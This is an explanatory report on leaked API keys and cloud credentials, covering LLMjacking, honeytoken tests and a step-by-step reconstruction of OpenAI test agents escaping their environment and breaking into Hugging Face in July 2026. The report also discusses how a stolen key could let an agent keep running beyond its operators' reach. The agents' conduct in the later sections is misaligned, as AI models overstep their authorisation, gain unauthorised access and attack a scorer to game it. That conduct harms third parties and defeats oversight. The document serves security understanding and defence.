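The developer couldn't tell this from the hub token's permissions. They cover models, datasets and Spaces, so the worst outcome would seem to be a damaged model. The employer might not know the sewing-machine project exists.

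The chain depends on a few choices that probably seemed unimportant. If the leaked hub token had been read-only, the thief couldn't have changed the demo. If the Space had held only a proxy token, the thief could have used the model but not reached the keys stored on Modal.

The chain also makes it harder to say how long a leak lasts. Copying the stored keys takes moments, so a hub token that works for one hour can expose keys that work for years. Cancelling the hub token afterwards doesn't cancel those keys, and they may not expire on their own. *Environment Secrets*, from Clarifai, another AI platform, says that secrets stored there don't expire and tells owners to delete and replace any that a stranger may have obtained.

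### Two break-ins at companies that store keys

Intruders can also start in the middle of such a chain, by breaking into a company that stores keys for many customers. In late May 2024 Hugging Face detected unauthorised access to its Spaces platform and suspected that someone had reached some of the stored keys. It cancelled a number of its own tokens that it found among them and emailed the owners. It also advised users to replace any key or token. That advice mattered because a Space can hold keys for any service, and Hugging Face couldn't cancel a user's AWS or OpenAI key.

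The company also changed how it manages the encryption of stored keys and removed the last of the organisation tokens, the type that Lasso had used six months earlier to download a private Microsoft model. It didn't say how the intruder got in or how many keys were involved. ITPro's *Hugging Face issues warning after detecting 'unauthorized access' to its Spaces platform* reported that the number of affected users was unconfirmed. The disclosure shows that an intruder probably reached stored keys, but it doesn't show that anyone used them.

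The April 2026 break-in at Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, began at another company, Context.ai, whose AI tool a Vercel employee used. According to the security company Trend Micro, malware that steals passwords and tokens had infected Context.ai in about February. The intruder obtained tokens that gave Context.ai's app access to its users' Google accounts.

According to Vercel (2026), the intruder then took over the employee's Google work account and used it to enter the employee's Vercel account. From there the intruder got into Vercel's internal systems, then listed and decrypted customers' environment variables. The affected customers' keys were at risk, even if they had leaked nothing themselves, because one employee of their hosting company had connected an AI tool to a work account.

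Vercel calls the exposed variables "non-sensitive", meaning only that customers hadn't marked them as sensitive. Vercel's systems could therefore turn them back into readable text. Vercel warns that they might include API keys, database passwords and signing keys, and tells customers to replace them. Marking a variable as sensitive stops people from reading the stored value later, but it can't stop malicious code inside the customer's application from reading a key the application uses.

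Vercel also warned customers that deleting their projects, or even their accounts, wouldn't be enough, because a key still works at the service that issued it after Vercel's copy is deleted. Vercel first identified a limited group of affected customers, then a few more accounts. It gave no totals and closed the incident on 16 October 2026.

### Google keys that gained access to Gemini

A key can also become more powerful after its owner deliberately publishes it. For over a decade, Google told developers that some of its API keys weren't secret. A website that shows a Google map, for instance, has to include a key in its public code, and that key mainly identified which project to bill. In February 2026, Leon reported in *Google API Keys Weren't Secrets. But then Gemini Changed the Rules* that many published keys now also worked for Gemini, Google's family of AI models.

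The problem arose because Google used the same kind of key for both purposes. By default, a new key worked with every service switched on in its project, including any switched on later. A developer could publish a map key, as Google instructed, and three years later a colleague could turn on Gemini in the same project. From then on, anyone could copy the key from the website and use it to make paid Gemini calls or read files the owner had uploaded to Gemini. Google didn't warn the owner that the key had gained this access.

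Truffle Security, Leon's employer, searched the November 2025 edition of Common Crawl and found 2,863 working keys with this problem. Their owners included large financial institutions, security companies and Google. One of Google's own keys had been on a public page since at least February 2023, before the Gemini API existed. Truffle Security used it to get a list of available models.

The company sells a scanner that finds such keys, but Google's response supports the finding. Four days after receiving the report in November 2025, Google replied that the keys were working as intended. A week later, after seeing examples from its own websites, it reclassified the problem as a bug. Demir and colleagues are right that some keys in these counts are safe to publish, but a key that was safe when a developer published it may no longer be.

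The evidence of actual harm is weaker. Truffle Security's *Google Fixes the Gemini API Key Privilege Escalation Issue* (2026) relays several personal accounts of unexpected bills, including a Reddit user's report of $82,000 in charges within 48 hours. That user described a stolen Gemini key, which might have been originally made for Gemini rather than for maps.

Google introduced its fix in stages. On 7 May 2026, it began blocking unrestricted keys that had long been unused. According to Google, Gemini stopped accepting unrestricted keys altogether on 19 June. New keys from Google AI Studio, its site for Gemini developers, are "authorization keys". Each is tied to a service account and limited to Gemini by default, so developers no longer get one key that works for both maps and AI.

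Google also planned to make Gemini reject all keys of the old type in September 2026, but it isn't clear whether that has happened. Abbi Labs' *Is the Google API key (AIza...) in your frontend safe?* (2026), a guide from a company that sells website scans, draws on Google's documentation and was up to date on 29 November, but it mentions only the rejection of unrestricted keys.

If Gemini still accepts restricted keys, a public key will work whenever its owner has put Gemini on the list of services the key may use. Abbi Labs describes how this can happen without the owner intending it. A developer asks an AI coding agent to add an AI feature to a website, and the agent finds a public Google key already in the code, reuses it, and adds Gemini to the key's list.

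## Stolen keys as a source of computing power

A stolen Gemini key gives a thief only model calls, but a stolen cloud key may also let the thief rent machines. An AI agent could use either kind of key, but model calls and machines would help it in different ways.

### What an agent could do with each

An agent's language model usually runs on the model developer's servers. A separate program sends the model its instructions, carries out the actions it chooses and saves the results. This program doesn't need a graphics processor, so it can run on a laptop or a cheap rented machine.

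An agent that finds a key for its own model can start more copies of itself, since each copy is a series of calls to that model. It could also keep running after the maker closes its usual account, because the calls would come from another customer's account. But the program that makes the calls still has to run somewhere. Some providers let a model run small pieces of code on their servers, but a model key doesn't usually come with a machine that the agent can set up as it likes. The maker can also end the calls by cancelling the key.

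On a rented machine, the agent can run tools, store files and keep the program around its model running where its operators may not be able to stop it. If the machine has GPUs, the agent can also run a model there, but only one whose files it has. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the files of their strongest models, so an agent built on one of these would have to steal those files to run a copy of itself. Otherwise it would have to use an open-weight model, whose files anyone can download, but which might be less capable or behave differently.

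The cheapest way for an agent like this to keep running after its account is closed would probably be to run its program on an ordinary machine without GPUs and use a stolen key to access the model.

### $600,000 of model calls in three weeks

METR (2026) reports that an attacker stole one of its keys in March 2026. A METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal machine rented from AWS, and had put an app for managing them on the web behind a Google login. The app was "vibe-coded" (mostly written by an AI), and a fault in it silently switched off the login, so anyone on the internet could open the app for several days.

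The machine held an API key for the account that METR uses for publicly available models. METR suspects that the attacker was searching new websites for AI projects that might expose such keys. The attacker asked one of the agents for its key, got it, and used it for three weeks. The calls would have cost about $600,000, but the model's developer had given METR free credits.

The $600,000 works out at about $28,600 a day, or $1,190 an hour. At Modal's price of about $4.29 an hour for an H100, the same money would keep 277 of them running continuously for the three weeks. But the whole amount was for model calls, and the stolen key couldn't be used to start a GPU. The attacker also set up lasting access to the researcher's rented machine, but the faulty app made that possible, not the key.

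METR gives three reasons why nobody noticed. Its staff often run very large tests, so they were used to heavy usage and to strange error messages about usage limits, many of which were false alarms. Its internal dashboard didn't show all users when the provider was rejecting requests for exceeding those limits. METR also wasn't paying, so it had no natural ceiling on spending, and keys of this kind couldn't be given a limit at the time. A paying customer might also have missed the early warning signs, but would eventually have received a bill.

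Once METR realised that the extra usage wasn't part of a test, it traced the theft to the researcher's machine. It shut the machine down, replaced every key on it, cut off the researcher's access and told the AI company. It found that the attacker had taken only one key. METR has since tightened its rules on keeping its keys on personal machines, and now reviews the security of any app that a researcher wants to put online. It has also extended its monitoring, reduced false alarms and added spending alerts "where possible".

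METR doesn't say who the attacker was or what the calls were for. In May, other attackers, or perhaps the same ones, used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses. Someone had warned METR that these attackers seemed to want money and might be looking for access to the most advanced models. METR found no sign that they obtained any private data.

### The trade in stolen model access

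Thieves can use stolen keys to sell access to AI models. For years, thieves typically used stolen AWS keys to send spam or mine cryptocurrency on rented machines, according to the security company Permiso. They then also began using the keys for Bedrock, the AWS service through which customers call models from Anthropic and other companies.

The cloud security company Sysdig named this kind of theft "LLMjacking" in May 2024. In the case it investigated, intruders stole cloud credentials through a flaw in a victim's web software. They apparently planned to sell access to Claude through a proxy, a server that passes on buyers' requests. Sysdig estimated that a victim who didn't notice could lose more than $46,000 a day.

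Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) raised the estimate to over $100,000 a day, because newer models cost more to use. Sysdig recorded more than 85,000 requests by attackers, 61,000 of them in one three-hour period in July 2024. About 95% of the prompts were for role-play. One user seemed to be a student at a Russian university who wanted help with a project about chatbots. Some of the demand clearly came from people who wanted free entertainment or lived where they couldn't buy access legally. However, Sysdig could read prompts only where the account kept a record of them, so more careful thieves may have had other purposes.

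Sysdig's two daily figures are estimates of what a theft could cost, but some victims have since received bills that large. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) reports attacks that cost victims hundreds of thousands of dollars. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) cites Google's finding that some victims incurred more than $100,000 in charges in a single day, and that some lost $1 million in total before anyone cut off the access.

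Small companies can face large bills too. Tech Newsday's *API key breach triggers $82K Gemini bill for developer team* (2026) gives more detail on what appears to be the $82,000 case reported on Reddit. The victim, a small company in Mexico, normally spent about $180 a month on AI. The thief's calls cost about $1,700 an hour, a higher rate than in the theft from METR. When the company spoke publicly, Google hadn't agreed to reduce the bill.

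In December 2024, Microsoft sued ten people over the theft of keys for Azure OpenAI, its service for calling OpenAI's models. The company had found the misuse that July and concluded that the thieves had collected the keys from public websites, according to ITPro's *Microsoft files suit against threat actors abusing AI services*. In February 2025, it named four alleged members of the group, which it calls Storm-2139, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Exposes LLMjacking Cybercriminals Behind Azure AI Abuse Scheme* (2025). They were in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

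Some members made the tools, others distributed them and customers used them to produce images, according to Information Security Buzz. The images included sexual images of celebrities made without their consent, according to Akin Gump's *Microsoft Files Amended Complaint in Case Against Malicious Use*. Microsoft also alleges that one defendant ran a proxy with what appear to be stolen Google keys. The complaint gives only Microsoft's account, but it is consistent with Sysdig's earlier observations of thieves reselling access through proxies.

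Resellers were still in business in 2026. *Operation Bizarre Bazaar* (Cohen and Fogel, 2026) describes a marketplace that offered models from more than 30 providers at 40% to 60% below the normal price and accepted PayPal. Cohen and Fogel's employer, Pillar Security, which sells protection for AI systems, set up decoy servers and recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026. That count doesn't measure the trade in stolen keys, because the attackers were mainly looking for servers that anyone could use without a key, and many of the sessions belonged to a separate campaign.

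David reports that another service, Jet Night, charges about $60 a month for unlimited use, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. At that price, a reseller would need 10,000 monthly subscriptions to take in the $600,000 that METR's stolen calls were worth. Thieves probably earn much less than their victims lose, but they can sell this cheaply because they don't pay for the calls.

There is no good count of victims. According to Business Standard (2026), the security company CrowdStrike found that running up a victim's AI bill was the most common harmful technique of its kind over the past year, but this ranking doesn't show how many companies were affected.

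### How soon thieves use a leaked key

Several companies have published AWS keys on purpose to see how quickly someone would use them. Such a key is called a decoy credential, or honeytoken.

For *Who's watching private repos turn public* (2026), Codatus put a working key in each of 75 private GitHub repositories, then made each repository public for between one minute and 12 hours. The first outsider used a key after six minutes, and most first visits came at around eight minutes. No outsider found the keys that were public for only a minute. Of the 139 recorded uses, 38 came after Codatus had made the repository private again, because hiding a repository doesn't disable a key that someone has already copied.

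Most of these uses did no harm in themselves. A single operation made 126 of them, only to check repeatedly that the keys still worked. Another eight were similar checks by someone running a secret scanner. The last five came from one machine that listed what was in the accounts. Nobody tried to start a machine or call a model, so a key found within minutes is not always used to steal computing power that quickly.

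Intruders went further in other tests. Clutch Security left keys on more than a dozen sites in 2024, according to Help Net Security's *The shocking speed of AWS key exploitation* (2024). Intruders explored the accounts, gave themselves more permissions and tried to use the machines for heavy computing. Cabra's *LLMjacking in the Wild* describes a test by Entro in which intruders looked up the available models and then tried hundreds of times to use them. Entro had set the permissions so that every call would fail. Comparitech's *AWS credentials found on Github and abused within 1 minute* reports the shortest delay between exposure and abuse.

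| Account of the test | Number of keys | Where they were | Time until someone used them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codatus | 75 | GitHub | 6 minutes at the earliest |
| Help Net Security, on Clutch's test | Not given | GitHub and Docker Hub | Minutes |
| | | PyPI, Pastebin and a developer forum | Hours |
| | | GitLab, Reddit, Stack Overflow and others | 1 to 5 days |
| | | npm and private gists | Nobody used them |
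| Cabra, on Entro's test | Not given | GitHub, Pastebin and Reddit | 17 minutes on average, 9 at the earliest |
| Comparitech | Not given | GitHub | 1 minute at the earliest |

Codatus, Clutch and Entro all sell, or plan to sell, security products, so they benefit from reporting short delays. But the tests consistently show that an owner has minutes rather than days to act after a key leaks on GitHub. The real delays could be even shorter, because Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that one attacker could probably recognise and avoid AWS accounts that appeared repeatedly. All of these tests used AWS keys, so thieves might be faster or slower with a hub token or a key for a model.

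### From a stolen key to a machine that stays on

*AI-assisted cloud intrusion achieves admin access in 8 minutes* (Brucato and Clark, 2026) describes an attack that Sysdig observed in November 2025, in which an intruder tried to get both model calls and GPUs. The intruder found AWS keys in the victim's public storage and gained administrator access within eight minutes. Brucato and Clark think the intruder used AI throughout, because the code contained mistakes typical of language models, such as a link to a repository that doesn't exist. They describe a person using AI rather than an agent acting alone.

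The intruder called nine different models with little trouble, but GPUs were harder to get. Five attempts to start one of AWS's most powerful GPU machines failed because AWS didn't have one available. The intruder then started a smaller machine with eight A100 processors, which cost $32.77 an hour, and shut it down after five minutes for reasons Brucato and Clark don't know. The victim lost less than $3 worth of GPU time.

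The shortage that stopped the larger machine wasn't a security measure, and a more patient thief could have tried again later. Cloud companies do deliberately control access by checking customers' payment details and sometimes their identity, and by setting quotas for how many GPUs each customer can run. New customers often start with a quota of zero or only a few GPUs.

These controls make it hard to open a new account under a false name and immediately rent a lot of hardware. They are much less effective against a stolen key, because the key's owner has already passed the checks, added a payment method and perhaps obtained a higher quota. A thief who needs more than the owner's quota has to request an increase, and the provider may refuse or contact the owner.

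What a thief can do with a stolen key also depends on its permissions. According to Red Sky Alliance's *LLMjacking*, FortiGuard Labs investigated a case in which a thief used a leaked administrator key to create a new user, subscribe to models and start calling them. In June 2026, the security company Darktrace saw someone try and fail to call models with another long-term AWS key (SiliconANGLE, 2026). That person then tried to create a new user, possibly to keep access if the owner cancelled the key.

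AWS can also restrict a key once it learns of a leak. In the Codatus test, this took between 4.5 and 9 hours, far longer than the intruder in Sysdig's case needed to take over an account. ramimac.me's *Intentionally Leaking AWS Access Keys* describes a test on GitLab in which AWS restricted a key 22 seconds after it was published, although the author had to turn on GitLab's secret detection first. The restriction blocks only some actions, according to Help Net Security, and the owner still has to cancel the key.

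Billing alarms can catch a thief who gets past all this, but they work best when the theft is large compared with the owner's normal spending. The machine with eight A100s would cost about $786 a day. A hobbyist would surely notice that, at the latest when the bill arrived, but a company that already rents hundreds of GPUs might not. METR failed to notice usage worth 36 times as much, though its circumstances were unusual.

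Cancelling a key stops model calls, but it doesn't necessarily stop a machine that is already running. One of the scripts in the November 2025 attack would have opened a separate way into a GPU machine that still worked after the victim cancelled the stolen AWS credentials. The machine would have appeared in the victim's account and bill, though, and the victim or AWS could have turned it off.

A thief who wanted lasting compute would therefore have to stay unnoticed or keep moving to new accounts. Moving requires a steady supply of keys with the right permissions. A thief running a model on the compromised accounts would also have to copy its files after each move, and a large model's files can be hundreds of gigabytes. Access to a hosted model is easier to replace, since another key for the same model will do.

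### Have agents done this on their own?

People already run agents on stolen computing power. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found criminals selling an autonomous hacking tool that runs on stolen AI keys. *LLMjacking evolved* (Clark, 2026) describes a similar tool that ran on someone else's model server in June 2026. The owner had left the server open to the internet, so the tool's user needed no key and faced no quota or bill. All the targets were private practice systems, which suggests that the user was still developing the tool.

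In both cases a person chose the source of computing power. Agents have also collected keys themselves. *Four ways AI has fundamentally changed the threat landscape in 2026* (Morin, 2026) describes an extortion attack in which an agent searched a victim's system for credentials, including keys for AI and cloud services. But a person had sent the agent to attack that victim, and Morin doesn't report that it used the keys to rent GPUs.

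The July 2026 intrusion comes closer, because OpenAI's agents used a Modal customer's sandbox and built relays on Hugging Face without a person directing them to. That gave them places to run code and relay traffic, but not a lasting supply of GPUs. None of the incidents described here shows an agent obtaining GPU capacity with a leaked key and keeping it without human direction. Such a case could have gone unnoticed or unpublished, since even METR took weeks to notice a theft from its own account.

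Agents that work inside AI companies may not need a leaked key, because they already have access to their company's systems. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concludes that such agents "plausibly had the ability and motive" to start a small group of agents running without human knowledge. An agent outside the company would first have to find a key and then get past the quotas, alarms and shutdowns.

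## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion, key by key

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's live systems, though nobody had told them to. They started with keys that strangers had left in public, and once inside they took more powerful keys from Hugging Face's own machines.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 exercises in which a model has to find and exploit a software flaw. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol, which was publicly available with safeguards, and an unreleased research model trained to be very persistent, which did most of the work.

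Hugging Face published a detailed account, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July, and OpenAI published a detailed technical report in August. Schneier's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the summary of Hugging Face's account at length. Delinea's *Every credential was a read* (2026) goes through Hugging Face's timeline one credential at a time. Delinea sells credential management products, so it has an interest in presenting the intrusion as a credential problem, but it quotes enough of Hugging Face's account to be useful.

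### Exposed tokens in May

OpenAI's agents had already used strangers' Hugging Face tokens two months earlier. On 13 May, during a training run with limited internet access, an agent needed a protein database file it couldn't find. It guessed that the exercise came from Hugging Face and looked for the file there with a user token that somebody had exposed publicly.

On 26 May, other agents found six more exposed tokens, and this time they wrote to users' repositories, starting at 20:04 UTC according to OpenAI. By 20:49 they had used a token to publish a Space that worked as a web proxy, fetching pages from the internet for them. Five minutes later, they used it to search Google for a file they had failed to download. They then set up another proxy using a second person's account.

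The agents had used leaked tokens to run a small program under somebody else's account. A read token would have let them look for the file but not build the proxy.

OpenAI says this happened in an unrelated research workload and that it has no evidence connecting it to the July intrusion. One of its teams noticed disallowed internet access around the same time.

Later reporting makes the May activity look more serious. CNA's *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* (2026), a Reuters story from 16 September, cites researchers who found that the agents had also probed the site for vulnerabilities. The News International's *OpenAI autonomous agents probed Hugging Face for vulnerabilities weeks before major breach* (2026) adds that the agents took over two user accounts and used them to send malformed files to Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's August report also mentions two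 accounts, but describes the agents only looking for files and building proxies.

### The login OpenAI gave its agents

One of the most useful credentials hadn't leaked. OpenAI gave many separate test runs the same login for Artifactory, a package store it ran inside its research network, from which its agents installed software. The login also let agents leave files for other agents to find, and from May they used the store as a message board.

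On 26 June, agents combined this login with a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens and became administrators of the store. Heavy use by the agents crashed it on 4 July. OpenAI took it offline the next day, rebuilt it, removed the shared login from new test runs and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. On 8 July, agents got back on the internet through a different flaw in Artifactory, and they soon had a new message board.

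The board made every later leak worse, because an agent that found a key could post it for hundreds of others to use.

### A login from a paste archive

At 18:14 on 9 July, agents found a login in a public archive of a paste site. The login belonged to a user of a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1", which stores container images and other software packages. The agents uploaded their first container image 45 minutes later.

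Until 13 July, the agents used the account to store attack files, data from Hugging Face and further credentials. OpenAI found no harm to Organization 1 beyond the use of this account.

The agents could also use the account to host software that other systems would fetch. They used images stored there to replace a trusted image in OpenAI's package store with one they controlled. OpenAI found no evidence that any of its machines ran the replacement.

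### The application on Modal

The agents' main base outside OpenAI was a container on Modal. A Modal customer was using it to host an application for CyberGym, another cybersecurity benchmark, and had left the application open to the internet. The agents first ran code there at 08:30 on 9 July and had full control of the container by that evening.

It isn't clear whether the agents needed a key. OpenAI writes in the body of its report that the application "did not require authentication", but in its table of events it writes that at 03:32 that morning, agents shared "a CyberGym API key" with instructions for exploiting the application. OpenAI doesn't explain the difference. Perhaps the key was for a part of CyberGym that the agents didn't need, or the application accepted requests with or without one.

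Either way, the name suggests that the key was for CyberGym, not for the customer's Modal account. OpenAI does not report that the agents had a Modal token or used one to start machines. They took over a container that the customer was already running. Modal says its "platform and isolation were not compromised in any way", and OpenAI's findings are consistent with that.

TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026), citing Reuters, says the agents compromised accounts at four services. OpenAI's report describes the Modal application, the Organization 1 account and Hugging Face in detail. It also mentions calls to other companies' APIs with exposed credentials, but doesn't name those companies.

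From the container, the agents could run code, relay traffic and use the keys they had found elsewhere. While stopping the intrusion, Hugging Face recovered some of the agents' logs from the container and used them to reconstruct about 17,600 actions, according to the summary that Schneier quotes.

### Fourteen write tokens

At 09:41 on 10 July, an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user tokens in a public dataset on Hugging Face. It confirmed that the accounts had write access and posted the tokens on the message board.

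OpenAI says its agents used exposed user credentials together with flaws in Hugging Face's systems, but it doesn't trace each of the 14 or say which account published the dataset that gave the agents access to Hugging Face's live systems the next day. Delinea writes that the agents had "no credential of any kind" at that point. That can only be true of Hugging Face's internal systems, since publishing a dataset requires a user account.

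Any user account would have worked, and a person can open one for free in a few minutes, but signing up may be harder for a program. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an investigation by outside researchers, reports that the agents tried to build software to solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep programs from signing up. The leaked tokens may have been useful mainly because they let the agents skip signing up. If so, it hardly mattered what the 14 owners kept in their accounts.

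### From a dataset to the company's own keys

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets, for example to display their first rows. The programs that do this, called workers, ran on the company's live systems and had some of its keys in their environment variables.

At 04:38 on 11 July, a dataset published by an agent caused a worker to return those variables by exploiting a flaw in how the worker read HDF5, a file format for scientific data. The agent hadn't run any code on the worker, but it now had keys to Hugging Face's AWS cloud and the password for an internal database. The credentials were on the message board 26 minutes later. An agent based on GPT-5.6 afterwards took one from the board and, without attacking anything itself, used it to read ten protected rows of an evaluation dataset.

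At 16:07 the agents exploited a second flaw, a template injection in software called Jinja2, and ran their first command on a worker. The workers belonged to a cluster, a group of machines managed together by Kubernetes. Each worker had a token that identified it to the cluster, and the worker could also get temporary credentials for the machine it ran on. According to Delinea, the agents used the machine's identity to get 24-hour tokens for more privileged software in the cluster. That evening they gained full control of a machine. Six minutes later, they logged in to the internal database with the password from the worker's environment.

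Then, between 20:23 and 21:32, they read a single stored object that held 136 keys. According to Hugging Face's timeline, as quoted by Delinea, everything that followed that day and the next stemmed from this.

One of the 136 was a key for adding machines to Hugging Face's VPN, the private network that connects its staff and systems. Tailscale (2026), the company that makes the VPN, says the key was long-lived and reusable, and Hugging Face used it to add machines for automated testing. The agents copied the key to machines outside the company and enrolled 181 of them over several days. Each received the same access as a testing machine.

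Sources differ on when this began. Delinea puts the first use at 21:23 on 11 July, within about an hour of the theft. OpenAI's table first shows the Modal container joining the VPN at 22:59 on 12 July, but that may not be the first of the 181 enrolments.

Another key belonged to a connector, software that gave access to Hugging Face's clusters. The company had used the same credential for many clusters and given it full administrative rights. According to Delinea, the agents used it to become administrators of two clusters within one second, then reached most of the others that accepted it. OpenAI describes slower progress, in which the agents first used the credential to list about 54 destinations and look around one cluster. Early on 12 July, they started their own containers in two more clusters, and at least one of the containers had access to the machine it ran on.

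The agents also took a signing key, which Hugging Face used to create tokens that its systems would trust. Anyone with the key can make new tokens instead of stealing them. The sources disagree about what the agents did with it. Delinea, which relied on Hugging Face's July account, says the agents were seen using forged tokens only to read their own private datasets. OpenAI later reported that an agent used a forged token to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. OpenAI's version is probably more complete, because the company had its own agents' records and the finding is unflattering to it.

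The last important group of keys gave access to Hugging Face's source code repositories. Network restrictions protected these repositories, so the agents used the VPN key and the code key together. They downloaded four private repositories. On 13 July they changed one of them and opened a draft pull request (a proposal to add the change to the main code), but nobody merged it.

The agents had tokens for the company's internal chat too, and Swarm traces reports that they searched it for information about their own evaluation.

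### A temporary credential that stopped one agent

One agent, based on GPT-5.6, got much less from its key. It repeated the template injection on a different worker and obtained temporary credentials for the machine running that worker. The credentials let it read information about the machine and the worker, but the system denied its requests to list more of the cluster or read the stored secrets.

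The agent failed because the credentials had narrow permissions, not because they were short-lived. But agents using the research model started with the same kind of credential and found a way to use it to obtain more powerful tokens.

Hugging Face's other controls also had mixed results. Dubach notes from the company's record that they denied 84 operations against its stores of credentials and cluster keys. But the agents still read the object with 136 keys, which they needed to do only once.

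### The credentials side by side

| Credential | Where it was | What it opened | What made it dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face user tokens: one on 13 May, six on 26 May | Exposed in public | Users' accounts, where agents built web proxies | They still worked, and some allowed changes |
| Shared Artifactory login | Supplied to the agents by OpenAI | The package store, which agents used as a message board | Many separate test runs had the same login |
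| Login for Organization 1 | Public archive of a paste site | One user's storage account | It still worked and allowed uploads |
| 14 Hugging Face user tokens | Public dataset on Hugging Face | Users' accounts | Write access |
| AWS keys and database password | A worker's environment variables | Cloud storage and an internal database | The worker could read them all, and the password had no expiry date |
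| Temporary machine credentials | Available to each worker | Little for one agent, but a route to stronger tokens for others | Workers could obtain them without needing them |
| VPN key | Stored with 135 other keys | The company's private network | Reusable and long-lived |
| Cluster connector credential | Stored with the VPN key | Several clusters | Shared between clusters, with full administrative rights |
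| Signing key | Hugging Face's internal systems | Private files in the company's storage | It could create new valid tokens |
| Source-code keys | Secrets stored in the cluster | Private code repositories | They allowed changes as well as downloads |

### Which steps needed a software flaw

A headline about leaked keys would leave out half of this story, and so would one about hacking. The agents alternated between the two.

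| Step | What it took |
|---|---|
| Using other people's Hugging Face accounts | A valid token |
| Storing files at Organization 1 | A valid login |
| Becoming administrators of OpenAI's package store in June | The shared login and a flaw in token renewal |
| Reaching the internet in July | A previously unknown flaw in Artifactory |
| Taking over the container on Modal | A weakness in the customer's application, and possibly a CyberGym key |
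| Reading a worker's keys | The HDF5 file-reading flaw |
| Running commands on workers | The Jinja2 template injection |
| Opening the database, the VPN and further clusters | Valid keys |
| Opening the source code | Two valid keys used together |

The agents also found another HDF5 flaw, a memory over-read, but it returned only a small piece of a worker's memory.

Delinea argues that the agents never had to defeat an authentication control at Hugging Face, and that ten of the twelve steps in its analysis were "reads" of something already there. But Delinea itself labels only four of the twelve as reads, and one of those four was possible only because of the HDF5 flaw. The argument also doesn't apply to OpenAI's side of the incident, where Artifactory accepted a forged token in June.

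Delinea is right, though, about what happened after the first command ran on a worker. The published accounts describe no further software flaw at Hugging Face after that point. The remaining obstacles were permissions, and the company had set some of them too broadly. For example, it acknowledged that it had no rule to reject new containers with privileged access to the machines they ran on.

The leaked user tokens gave access only to their owners' accounts, so the agents needed the two flaws to get from those accounts to the company's internal keys.

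### What the agents reached

The agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's workers. They went from a single worker to administrative access in several clusters in under 13 hours, according to OpenAI. This all happened over a weekend. Hugging Face's detection system correctly connected the signs of an attack but didn't escalate them, according to Delinea. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach someone within minutes on any day.

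The agents opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggest a link to ExploitGym or CyberGym. They also read some technical records of searches in datasets. Hugging Face found no tampering with public models, datasets or Spaces. It also checked its published packages and container images and found them clean.

Dubach warns that the figure of five datasets is easy to misread because it leaves out the internal database, the clusters and the code. OpenAI's report, published after Hugging Face's count, mentions an agent that copied rows from a private dataset into a public one, and another that put an encrypted copy of a private 16 MB benchmark archive on the site. It doesn't say whether the rows and the archive came from the five datasets Hugging Face counted.

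The agents did little damage compared with the access they had. They held administrative rights in several clusters and could presumably have deleted data or disrupted the site. Delinea reports that whenever they sent a destructive command to the cloud service, they used a test mode that changes nothing. Hugging Face's customers were therefore protected partly because the agents were not trying to do damage, which a company cannot rely on.

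### What happened to the stolen keys

Hugging Face cancelled and replaced the affected keys and announced the intrusion on 16 July, without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked the company whether the intruder had reached any of OpenAI's data.

On 19 July an alert led OpenAI to investigate its own agents. The next day, a week after the intrusion ended, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among the files from the Organization 1 account and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, describes this as the moment when OpenAI realised that both companies were looking at the same incident.

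Copies of the keys stayed online much longer, for more than two months. In September, Swarm traces found Hugging Face API keys and other sensitive data in a large set of public links that the agents had created. Hugging Face hadn't known about this set, but confirmed that it had revoked all the keys in July, so anyone who found the copies after that couldn't have used the keys.

On 13 July, agents stole the key that OpenAI's Artifactory store used to sign administrator tokens, and they left a copy in a part of the store that anyone on the network could read without logging in. On 19 July, agents based on a different unreleased model found the copy and used it to make themselves administrators. The same day, agents used stolen cloud credentials to read 956 secrets in the service where OpenAI stored them. OpenAI says these events played no part in the attack on Hugging Face.

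### Why the agents wanted the keys

Hugging Face believed that the agents were trying to steal the solutions to their exercises. The AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research examined the agents' records with OpenAI's permission and reached a somewhat different conclusion. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked.

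Many of these agents were working on exercises that could not be solved as intended. They had already found a way to produce the right answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would reject answers obtained by cheating. Some recognised that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task and took part anyway.

METR's reading is better supported because its investigators had about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning, while Hugging Face could see only the agents' actions. But the transcripts contained too much text for people to read, so METR used AI agents for much of the analysis, and it describes them as often unreliable.

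### A new kind of attack or an ordinary failure?

OpenAI calls the abilities its agents showed "a critical shift in the security landscape". It describes the incident as the first known case of a group of automated agents carrying out an attack without authorisation. In its view, companies can no longer assume that a sophisticated attack needs constant human direction, or that attackers will try one idea at a time. Agents can share what they find and combine small weaknesses that look harmless when a security team assesses each one separately.

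Others see an ordinary failure to isolate systems. OpenAI ran agents with reduced safeguards in an environment that had an indirect route to the internet, and Hugging Face let strangers' files reach programs that held important keys. Krol, a practitioner commenting on Hugging Face's account, writes that human testers already use, by hand, every technique the attack needed. Schneier compares the attack with the Morris Worm, a self-spreading program that also began as an experiment and escaped from a lab, disrupting much of the internet in 1988. He asks why nobody is charging OpenAI under American computer crime law.

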